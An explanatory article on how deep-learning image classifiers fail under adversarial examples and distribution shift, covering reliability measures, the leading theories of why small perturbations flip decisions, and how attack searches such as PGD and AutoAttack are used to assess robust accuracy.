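# Adversarial examples and distribution shift in the reliability assessment of deep-learning classifiers

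## What it means for a classifier to be reliable, and how it can fail

A deep-learning classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, to one of a fixed set of classes. It uses a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic governed by adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure changes the weights until the network's answers mostly match the labels on a large collection of examples. People use these classifiers to sort mail, read medical scans and recognise road signs. Many classifiers score very well on test data but make errors when someone deliberately makes a small change to an input, or when the light, the place or the camera differs from what the training data contained. Reliability assessment is the attempt to predict how often such errors will occur and how serious they will be.

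To the network, a photograph is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and an ordinary 8-bit image stores each of them as a whole number from 0 to 255. From this list the network computes one raw score per class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. If zₖ is the score of class k, its share is

exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The classifier chooses the class with the largest share, and that share normally serves as its stated confidence (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). For example, scores of 4, 2 and 1 for dog, cat and horse become shares of about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the classifier answers "dog" with confidence 0.84. The shares add up to one whatever the picture shows, and the formula has no option for "none of these".

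Developers measure a classifier's accuracy by holding back some labelled examples, the test set, and counting how many it classifies correctly. Its clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered test inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. As in an opinion poll, results from a sample are used to estimate results for the whole population. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) states formally that the average error over a sample approaches the true average error as the sample grows, provided that the sample comes from the population in question. This means the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and true classes Y has to be the same in the data and in use. With 10,000 test images and 95% accuracy, the sampling error is less than half a percentage point either way, but adding more test images does not correct for sampling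 the wrong population. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore advises that accuracy figures should always come with test sets representative of expected use.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that the classifier gets it wrong even though its true class is unchanged. For example, a spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through, but the message still advertises the same thing. Security specialists call this an evasion attack, as does NIST (2025) in its classification of attacks on machine learning.

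With images, the alteration can be invisible. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the class that GoogLeNet, a well-known image network, gave to a photograph by shifting its values by the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. A classifier can also make such errors with high confidence. They also tested handwritten digits, allowing a much larger change, a quarter of the range from blank to ink, which still left the digits easy for people to read. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

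Researchers mostly use two measures of how much an image has been changed. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single colour value. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest distance the attacker is allowed. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, each colour value may move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, and all of them may do so at once. An L2 budget limits the combined change instead. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) lists the customary budgets for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, as 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 (with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 could move every one of them by about two steps, or a single one by 127. For ImageNet, a collection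 of larger photographs, the customary budgets are 4/255 for L∞ and 3.0 for L2.

These budgets are conventions based on the assumption that such small changes cannot alter what the picture shows, and real attackers can exceed them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such distance limits are "highly limited" as a picture of real threats. They defend the limits on the grounds that a classifier that fails within them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too, and that a precise limit at least makes claims testable. On their account, withstanding attacks within the budget does not imply safety outside it.

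The budget is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, wants and may change. An attacker may want any error or a particular one. For example, the maker of a malicious program wants the classifier to label the program harmless. A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see its answers. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker has full knowledge, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

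Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on the public leaderboard RobustBench has a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at L∞ 8/255. The best ordinary classifier has a clean accuracy of 99.5%. Making a classifier resistant to attack therefore still lowers its accuracy on unaltered images, though part of that gap reflects differences in network design. The 75.28% also applies only to the threat model under which it was measured. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, states that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across different ones.

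### Distribution shift

A classifier can fail without an attacker. If developers train a car's vision system on pictures taken by day and the owner drives at night, the change in contrast and brightness may reduce its accuracy. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use this example of distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs a classifier receives in use and those it was trained on. Such differences take several forms, which harm reliability in different ways.

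In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relationship between inputs and labels, P(Y | X), stays the same. Night driving is one example. In another, from Tamang and colleagues, the training pictures show a dog sitting in front of grass, and the new picture shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog", but a classifier that relied on the grass may miss it.

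The class frequencies, P(Y), can also change while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X | Y), stays the same. A classifier that gets 2% of dogs and 10% of cats wrong has an error rate of 6% on a test set of half dogs and half cats. In a shelter where 90% of the animals are cats, its error rate rises to 9.2%, even though its error rate for each class is unchanged. The proportions of groups that are not classes matter too. ISO/IEC's draft international standard *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) gives the example of a speech recogniser meant for equal numbers of men and women whose actual users are 80% men.

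A classifier can also receive inputs that belong to none of its classes. Tamang and colleagues imagine showing a fox to a classifier whose only classes are dog and cat. Neither answer is correct, but softmax still divides the probability between them, possibly very unevenly. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for the European market encountering a Chinese traffic sign.

The terminology for these shifts varies between papers. Hodge and colleagues classify a newly added class as "label shift". *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls this "semantic shift" and reserves "label shift" for changes such as reweighted or mislabelled classes. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) treats changed class frequencies and a new class as one combined problem, since the two often occur together in practice. Some papers add concept shift, in which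 the inputs stay the same but the meaning of a label changes, as when a company decides that newsletters now count as spam.

An assessor usually cares about causes as well as statistical form, because the cause determines what to test. Environmental shift comes from changes in the surroundings, such as rain, fog, season or a new country. A change of camera, scanner or other sensor, or of its settings, can alter the input even when the scene is identical. Hodge and colleagues mention cameras that produce blurred images and sensor mountings that degrade and start to vibrate. Either cause mostly changes the inputs, but a car exported from the United States to Britain meets different weather, different road layouts and a different mix of vehicles at once.

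The processor and memory on which a classifier runs can affect its reliability even when the input distribution has not shifted. A memory fault can flip one of the bits that store a weight, so that an ordinary photograph passes through a network slightly different from the one its developers tested. Hardware can also matter without a fault. ISO/IEC notes in the draft standard that fitting a network to a particular chip can mean changing its numerical precision, and that this can affect robustness. Carlini and colleagues exclude deliberate bit flips from the study of adversarial examples because an attacker who can rewrite the weights has no need to disguise an input.

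### Robustness is not reliability

A classifier is robust if its decision holds when the input changes, and reliable if it gives correct results over its expected use. A classifier can easily have one property without the other. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every input. Neither an attacker nor a change in the weather can alter its decision, so it is perfectly robust but useless. The paper concludes that evidence of robustness supports a claim of reliability only if the assessor checks the decisions against the true class, not merely against the classifier's earlier answer.

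Official definitions distinguish robustness from reliability in slightly different ways. NIST defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under varied circumstances, and reliability as the ability to perform as required without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. In one ISO/IEC quality model, robustness is a component of reliability. The definitions of reliability all refer to conditions of use, which a test score alone does not specify.

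The operational profile fills it in. It is a probability distribution over the inputs expected in actual use, an idea that Zhao and colleagues take over from software engineering. Given such a profile Op(x), the failure probability per input is

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx,

where I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. This is the animal-shelter sum again, with every possible input in place of two classes: each error counts in proportion to how often its input turns up. Ordinary test accuracy is an estimate of 1 − λ on the assumption that the test set mirrors the profile. Zhao and colleagues warn that the assumption may well be false, since developers often collect equal numbers of each class on purpose, to make the classifier good at all of them.

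A system can also tolerate a fair number of errors if it gives warning of them. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts calibration and out-of-distribution detection towards reliability, along with accuracy and the two kinds of robustness. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the deep networks of the day were typically overconfident, although *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) identified families of networks that are both accurate and well calibrated. Out-of-distribution detection means flagging inputs outside what the classifier was built to handle, such as the fox, so that a person or a backup system can take over.

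### Whether a failure exists, and how often failures occur

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the small alterations allowed to a photograph makes the classifier err. The photograph fails a worst-case measure, which checks whether any allowed alteration causes an error, but scores 99.99% on an average-case measure, which tracks how often errors occur. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) relates the two measures through p, the probability that the decision survives random noise. Average-case robustness is p itself, while adversarial robustness concerns only whether p is less than one.

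In the notation of Carlini and colleagues, a worst-case measure takes the maximum loss over all alterations x′ within distance ε of an input x, and then averages over inputs:

E [ max L(f(x′), y) ].

Here L(f(x′), y) is the penalty for the classifier's answer f(x′) when the true class is y. Replacing the maximum with an average over randomly drawn alterations gives an average-case measure. The worst-case version still averages over the test inputs. Robust accuracy, for example, takes the worst case around each picture and then a simple count across pictures, so it is not a failure rate for any real stream of inputs.

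Worst-case performance clearly matters when there is an attacker, because an attacker searches for the one alteration that works. Carlini and colleagues argue that measuring it is useful even without an attacker. Random testing can rarely distinguish a system that fails one time in a billion from one that never fails, because a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure. If a capable adversary searches for failures and finds none, that is strong evidence against accidental failures as well. But the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was. Computing the true worst case is usually intractable, whereas a few hundred or a few thousand random samples often give a decent estimate of the average.

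Others think the worst case is the wrong standard for most purposes. A classifier meets it perfectly only if it withstands every permitted alteration of every input, which, according to *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019), will very rarely be achievable. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, assigns worst-case measures to security and average-case measures to reliability and safety, where it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that training for the average case produces accurate but brittle classifiers, while training for the worst case produces overly conservative ones. As a compromise, they ask for robustness to most alterations instead of all.

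Zhao's division seems broadly right, but an average-case figure depends on which alterations the assessor draws and how often, and someone has to justify that choice. If no alteration within the budget causes an error, the failure rate within that budget is zero. But a low failure rate doesn't rule out a worst-case error, because even if only one alteration in a billion causes an error, an attacker could find it.

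## Theory: why small or unfamiliar changes alter a classifier's decision

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) began research on adversarial examples in deep networks with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong class, and searched for the smallest change, by L2 distance, that would make the network assign that class. The search succeeded for every picture and network they tested, and the changes were hardly visible to people. The image network AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich".

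The alterations also worked on networks they were not made for. Handwritten digits altered to fool one network caused a 20.3% error rate in a smaller one, while random noise about one and a half times as large caused no errors. Many of the altered digits fooled networks trained on none of the same examples. An explanation therefore has to account for this transfer, and for why random noise does not produce errors so close to the original images. Szegedy and colleagues proposed that the errors lie in small pockets scattered through the space of possible images, so random sampling would rarely hit them.

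*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) reports the same weakness in detectors of malicious PDF files. The attack uses the classifier's gradient, a list of numbers showing how the score would respond to a small change in each part of the input. The attacker changes the file step by step in the direction that makes it look more legitimate to the classifier, up to a maximum distance from the original. The method works on support vector machines, an older and simpler kind of classifier, as well as on neural networks, so a network's depth alone cannot be the cause.

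### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that adversarial examples arise because classifiers behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that it has n inputs with weights of average size m, and that an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way, and it moves by

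ε · m · n.

For a CIFAR-10 picture with n = 3,072 colour values, weights of size m = 0.05 and a limit of ε = 8/255 on the change to each value, the score moves by about 4.8. If the attacker instead picks the direction of each change at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by ε · m · √n, or about 0.09. The first movement is larger by a factor of √n, which is about 55 here and about 388 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

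Suppose this score is the lead of "dog" over "cat" and equals 2. The aligned change gives "cat" a lead of 2.8 instead. Random noise of the same size would have to shift the score 23 times as much as it typically does to reverse the decision. The chance of that is below one in 10¹⁰⁰, so no feasible amount of random testing would find the error.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them largely from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether this near-linearity was enough to cause errors by taking a single step, moving every input value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. On CIFAR-10, an ε of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15% on images whose values had a spread of about 0.5. In a separate test on digits, the error rate on adversarial examples was 89.4% after ordinary training,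 and 86.2% and 90.4% after training with two kinds of random noise. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples as the network learns, cut it to 17.9%. The linear explanation predicts this difference, since random noise almost never aligns with the harmful direction.

Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and change slope at the borders between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more borders than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. That conclusion seems too strong, because a network whose slope changes slightly at many borders can still be nearly linear along the path, and the explanation only requires that the small pushes keep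 adding up across the budget. The success of the one-step attack suggests that they usually do.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves the same scaling for deep convolutional networks with random, untrained weights. This standard design applies the same small filters across a whole picture. With probability at least 95%, a single gradient step reverses the network's decision, and for most inputs the step is only about 1/√n of the input's length. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth units, which excludes the popular ReLU unit, whose graph has a sharp corner. It also leaves a constant factor unspecified, so nobody can use it to calculate a robust accuracy.

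Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with enough units can represent a function that stays constant around every training image, which leaves the question of why ordinary training does not produce one.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that ordinary training rewards any signal that helps to predict the class, including signals that a tiny change can reverse. They define a feature as any function f(x) that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the class:

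E[ y · f(x) ] > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each input:

E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A fragile feature meets the first condition but not the second. An example would be an imperceptible texture that is slightly more common in pictures of cats. The texture means nothing to a person, but a training procedure that counts only correct answers provides no reason to prefer ears or a tail.

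"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) draws its best evidence from a relabelling experiment. The researchers took each training picture, picked a new class at random, altered the picture imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier gave it the new class, and changed its label to match. To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled, such as an apparently unaltered dog labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10 it got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

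A stricter version of the experiment guarded against the possibility that some visible trace of the new class had leaked into the pictures. Every picture of a given class received the same wrong label, so that all dogs might be labelled "horses". A classifier that learned from the visible features would then call real dogs horses and do worse than chance. The new classifier still got 43.7% right, so the tiny alterations must have carried real information about their target classes. This also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks trained separately on similar data will learn many of the same fragile features.

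The features may be more recognisable to humans than they first appear. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the alterations several networks produce for the same picture tends to cancel the noise and reveal recognisable shapes, including those of a frog. But the paper does not rule out other causes of adversarial examples, and there is good evidence for them. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new classifier learns nothing.

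Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common such cases are. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and checked whether each adversarial example also changed the copies' outputs. An example that does so has probably altered a real feature of the data. If the copies' outputs barely change, the attack has found a blind spot in one set of weights, which Crawford and colleagues call a bug. They measured the change on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as the difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes.

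For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful adversarial examples scored below 0.1 at a perturbation budget of 1/255, but only 0.2% did at the usual budget of 8/255. For an adversarially trained network, 36.6% did at 8/255. Fragile features therefore account for nearly all failures of ordinary classifiers under standard test conditions, while bugs still account for a substantial share of failures in robust ones.

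The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. A training method that favours weights that still perform well when changed slightly removed most of the bugs when only small perturbations were allowed. It did not make the features harder to change, which still took about 3 of the 255 colour steps on average, compared with about 13 after adversarial training. The exact shares of bugs and features depend on the attack, since a gradient search tends to favour real features, and on the assumption that copies of a network learn the same features as the original.

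### Errors in noise and the geometry of many dimensions

Another group of explanations starts from the ordinary errors that every imperfect classifier makes. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even a small region of errors lies close to almost every point. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves this for artificial data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. If a classifier errs on 1% of the surface, the errors are farthest from the average point when they form a cap, the piece that a flat plane slices off. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a plane that cuts off 1% passes very near the centre. With 3,072 dimensions and a radius of 1, half of all points lie within about 0.04 of the cap, whereas two random points are about 1.4 apart. The result holds for any classifier, however it was trained.

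Photographs, however, do not fill a sphere evenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says the sphere result probably does not by itself explain adversarial examples in practice, because real data may follow a much more structured, lower-dimensional shape.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, brought the argument closer to real pictures. They took a photograph, added random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and counted the share μ of noisy copies that a classifier got wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance from the clean photograph to the nearest error is

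d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. The noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture lie about 5.5 away from the original. A 1% error rate at that distance therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most test images lay close to the predicted relationship. In one example, noise that moved a photograph of a panda a distance of about 31 caused a network to classify it as "miniature poodle" one time in a thousand. The formula predicted that the nearest error of this kind would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. When the search allowed any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024. The formula gives the right order of magnitude in many cases, but it does not give a radius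 within which an image is safe.

For the noisy copies themselves, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half lie within d of an error, whatever the shape of the classifier's boundary. A classifier would need an error rate of at most about three in ten million in noise of σ = 0.1 to keep errors at least 0.5 away from most noisy copies, 0.5 being the customary L2 limit for CIFAR-10. Random noise is a simple kind of distribution shift, so this result connects the two ways in which classifiers fail. A classifier that makes occasional errors on grainy pictures should be expected to have adversarial examples too. The argument covers only noise and does not apply directly to other shifts, such as rain or a new camera.

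Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, distinguish more sharply between ordinary test errors and adversarial errors. They built an artificial visual task in which they knew the true class boundary and could supply almost unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors clustered near the true boundary, on pictures that people also find hard, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When they allowed only alterations that produced another valid picture of the task, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Training with random noise had a similar effect. These results are compatible with those of Ford and colleagues, who derive adversarial examples from errors on noisy pictures rather than clean ones. They also mean that a low error rate on clean test pictures is poor evidence of how a classifier will handle slightly altered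 versions of them.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that the regions a network assigns to each class are far too large. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident that it saw, for example, a cat. They repeated this many times and measured in how many directions the resulting images varied. If vᵢ is the variance in direction i, the effective number of directions is

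(Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ².

The region that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class extends in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of that class. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every picture, which would explain why a small change can move any photograph into any class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions that extended in fewer directions, although the figure for the most robust was still about 250.

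The correlation fits the theory, but the method may partly produce it. Each search starts from noise that varies in every direction and stops as soon as the network is confident. If the "cat" region is close by, the search changes the noise very little, so the final images still vary in many directions. The number of directions is then largely another measure of how close the region is, and the correlation cannot establish that the region's size causes the weakness.

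### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

If fragile features help a classifier to predict, ignoring them may reduce its accuracy. Suppose that one conspicuous signal distinguishes dogs from cats correctly in 95% of pictures and that no small change can alter it. Suppose also that 3,072 faint signals each average +0.05 for dogs and −0.05 for cats, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. Each faint signal is nearly useless alone, but the sign of their average gives the right answer 99.7% of the time. An attacker who can shift each signal by 0.1 can swap the averages for dogs and cats, and a classifier that relies on them is then wrong 99.7% of the time. A robust classifier has to ignore the faint signals, which limits its accuracy to 95%. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues used a model of this kind to argue that robustness can be at odds with accuracy.

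Ilyas and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their own model, but they also describe a very similar setting in which robust training finds a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier that ordinary training misses. Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict therefore depends on the data, in particular on whether an attacker can turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of another with a change of the allowed size.

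In real image collections, pictures of different classes are apparently too far apart for an attacker's small changes to make them coincide. Zhao and colleagues report a finding by Yang and colleagues (2020) that such pictures lie at least 2r apart, where r is normally three to seven times ε, the largest change that robustness researchers let an attacker make. If so, balls of radius ε around pictures of different classes do not touch. A rule that gives each ball its picture's class then makes no errors on those pictures, with or without an attacker.

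This is a strong reply to the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict on such data, and it suggests that the accuracy robust training loses in practice is not a mathematical necessity. But it proves only that a suitable rule exists, not that a training procedure can find one that also works on new pictures. The separation was observed in finite collections, and a larger collection could contain closer pairs, or pictures that people cannot classify with certainty. Zhao and colleagues, who use the separation to divide up the input space for testing, concede that r is hard to estimate.

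### Unfamiliar inputs

Distribution shift raises a related problem, because training rewards any signal that predicts the class in the collected data, including some that don't predict it elsewhere. Relying on such signals is called shortcut learning. A typical case is a classifier that recognises a dog by the grass behind it. Grass is not fragile in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, since no imperceptible change can remove it from a photograph. It stops predicting dogs elsewhere because the link between them was specific to the collected data.

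An ordinary test set cannot reveal a shortcut if it contains the same link. Let s be +1 when a picture shows the shape of a dog and −1 otherwise, and let g be +1 when there is grass and −1 otherwise. A classifier answers "dog" when

a · s + b · g > 0.

If s and g always agree in the data, all classifiers with positive a and b classify every image in the training and test sets the same way. For a dog on a beach, s = +1 and g = −1, so the total is a − b. A classifier with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 gets this image right, while one with the weights swapped gets it wrong. The random starting weights could determine which of the two training produces.

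D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. The data and the training procedure allow many classifiers that score equally well on the test set but behave differently on other inputs. Underspecification overlaps with shortcut learning, though either can occur without the other. If every training run learns the same shortcut, comparing the resulting classifiers will not reveal it. If the runs produce classifiers that disagree on unfamiliar inputs, an assessor can detect this by comparing their outputs, without knowing the correct answers.

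Training penalises a classifier's errors only where there are examples, so its score on very unfamiliar inputs can take almost any value. Biggio and colleagues noticed this when their searches reached regions without examples of either class. Salvatore and colleagues found it in CLIP, a network that matches pictures to descriptions. They produced images that look like noise but match "a photo of a bedroom" with a score of 0.6, about twice what real pictures typically reach for a vague description. A meaningless string of letters in place of the description worked equally well.

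Theory can bound a classifier's error rate after a shift only under strong assumptions. If the correct labels stay the same and no kind of input is more than C times as common in use as in the population the test data came from, the error rate in use is at most C times the test error rate, because each error counts at most C times as heavily. With a test error rate of 1% and C = 5, it cannot exceed 5%. If a share q of the inputs in use are of kinds absent from that population, the bound rises by q, since the classifier could get all of them wrong. The theory does not supply C or q. For photographs, C is hard even to define usefully, because no two are alike, so an assessor has to test the classifier under the changed conditions.

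Robustness within a perturbation budget also does not ensure that a classifier has learned the intended distinction. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, on each of which two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers in the study matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures designed to divide it from another. The average had to be one half, because the two classifiers always gave different answers and each person had to choose one of them. The results from 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. These classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.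 Because the pictures were chosen to be divisive, these figures are not failure rates for ordinary use, but they show that classifiers can resist small changes and still place the boundaries between classes where people would not.

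## Attack searches: looking for the worst input within a budget

Random noise almost never produces the small changes that fool a classifier, so an assessor has to search for them to find out whether they exist. Most searches follow the gradient, and nearly all published robust accuracy figures come from searches of this kind. For years, many of those figures were much too high.

### From one step to many

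A search needs a number to push up. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss L, which is the negative logarithm of the share that the classifier gives to the true class. If a picture of a dog gets a share of 0.84 for "dog", the loss is 0.17. If the share falls to 0.11, the loss rises to 2.2. Training software already computes how the loss depends on each weight, and the same calculation also shows how it depends on each colour value of the picture. In these terms, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is

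x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y)).

Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to the picture, and the sign function reduces it to +1 or −1 for each colour value. The attack takes about as long as classifying the picture a few times. However, it assumes that the gradient at the original picture still points the right way at the edge of the budget. Where the loss is curved, one long step can miss an error that several shorter steps would have found.

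Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and measures the gradient afresh at each one. (The name comes from optimisation, where the aim is usually to go down. Here the search climbs.) With α as the length of a step, the rule is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y)) ].

The symbol Π stands for the projection, which brings the picture back within the budget when a step takes it outside. For an L∞ budget, the projection clips each colour value that has changed by more than the budget. Suppose a value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and each step is 2. Five upward steps would take it to 110, so the projection sets it back to 108. A value that starts at 252 can only reach 255, the highest the image format allows. For an L2 budget, the projection shrinks all the changes by the same factor. If the altered picture is 0.8 away from the original and the budget is 0.5, the projection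 multiplies every change by 0.625.

PGD can still get stuck, so careful assessors start it from several random points within the budget and check whether more steps help. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which proposes a new randomised classifier, uses five random starts and runs of 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. If robust accuracy still drops between 50 and 100 steps, the search has not finished.

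### AutoAttack

The person running PGD, often the inventor of the defence being tested, has to choose the step length, the number of steps and the loss. A poor choice makes a classifier look more robust than it is. In 2020 Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, which removes most of these choices by running four fixed attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

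The first attack is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with large steps, and when progress stalls, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far.

The second attack uses the same procedure with a different loss, because the gradient of cross-entropy can round to zero when the scores are far apart. Multiplying the scores of 4, 2 and 1 for dog, cat and horse by 100 leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged, but the share for "cat" falls to about e⁻²⁰⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero too, and PGD has no direction to step in. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, uses the raw scores. In its simplest form, it divides the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. In the example this is (4 − 2)/(4 − 1),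 or 0.67, and multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change it. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims for one chosen wrong class at a time.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the nearest misclassified picture instead of the worst picture within a fixed budget. At each step it treats the classifier as linear around the current picture, calculates where the boundary with another class would then lie, and moves there while staying close to the original. The classifier fails if the nearest misclassified picture found is within ε of the original.

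The fourth attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed square patches of the picture, checks the classifier's new scores, and keeps a change only if it brings the classifier closer to an error. It needs more tries than the others, but it also works when the gradient is useless.

AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein used it to retest more than 50 published defences. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that robust accuracy was lower than the defences' inventors had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points. The difference is smaller when the original test was competent. Reznik and colleagues list scores for four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers under AutoAttack and a 100-step PGD attack. The weakest falls from 46.5% under PGD to 42.2% under AutoAttack, and the strongest from 63.9%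 to 62.3%.

### Why a search gives only an upper bound

A successful attack proves that an error exists, since anyone can feed the altered picture to the classifier and watch it fail. A failed attack proves nothing of the sort, because the search may have missed the error. If R is the share of test pictures that no permitted alteration can turn into an error, and R_A is the share that survives attack A, then

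R ≤ R_A.

Adding attacks can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy, R, but never raise it. Suppose one attack breaks 500 of 1,000 pictures and a second breaks 450, including 30 that survived the first. Together they break 530, so robust accuracy is at most 47%, not 50%. Assessors therefore combine several different attacks and count a picture as broken if any of them breaks it. A lower bound on R requires a certificate, which is a different kind of method.

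The bound holds for the pictures the assessor tested. The 62.3% above comes from a random sample of 1,000 pictures, so the figure for all of ImageNet's validation pictures could be about three points higher or lower.

Because each figure is only a bound, the choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two defences. *NADD* (2026) proposes a purification defence, which cleans each image with a generative model before it is classified. On CIFAR-10, this defence does worse than adversarially trained networks under PGD but better under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack, so the second result is weak evidence that the purification defence is better. A fairer comparison would use each defence's lower score.

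### Hidden gradients and tailored attacks

A classifier's design can also unintentionally make a gradient search fail. For example, a defence might round every colour value in a picture to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network classifies it. A tiny change to a value usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at its starting point. But 103 rounds to 96 and 105 rounds to 112, so an attacker who changes a value by 2 can change the network's input by 16. The errors still exist, and the rounding may have made some of them easier to reach. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients.

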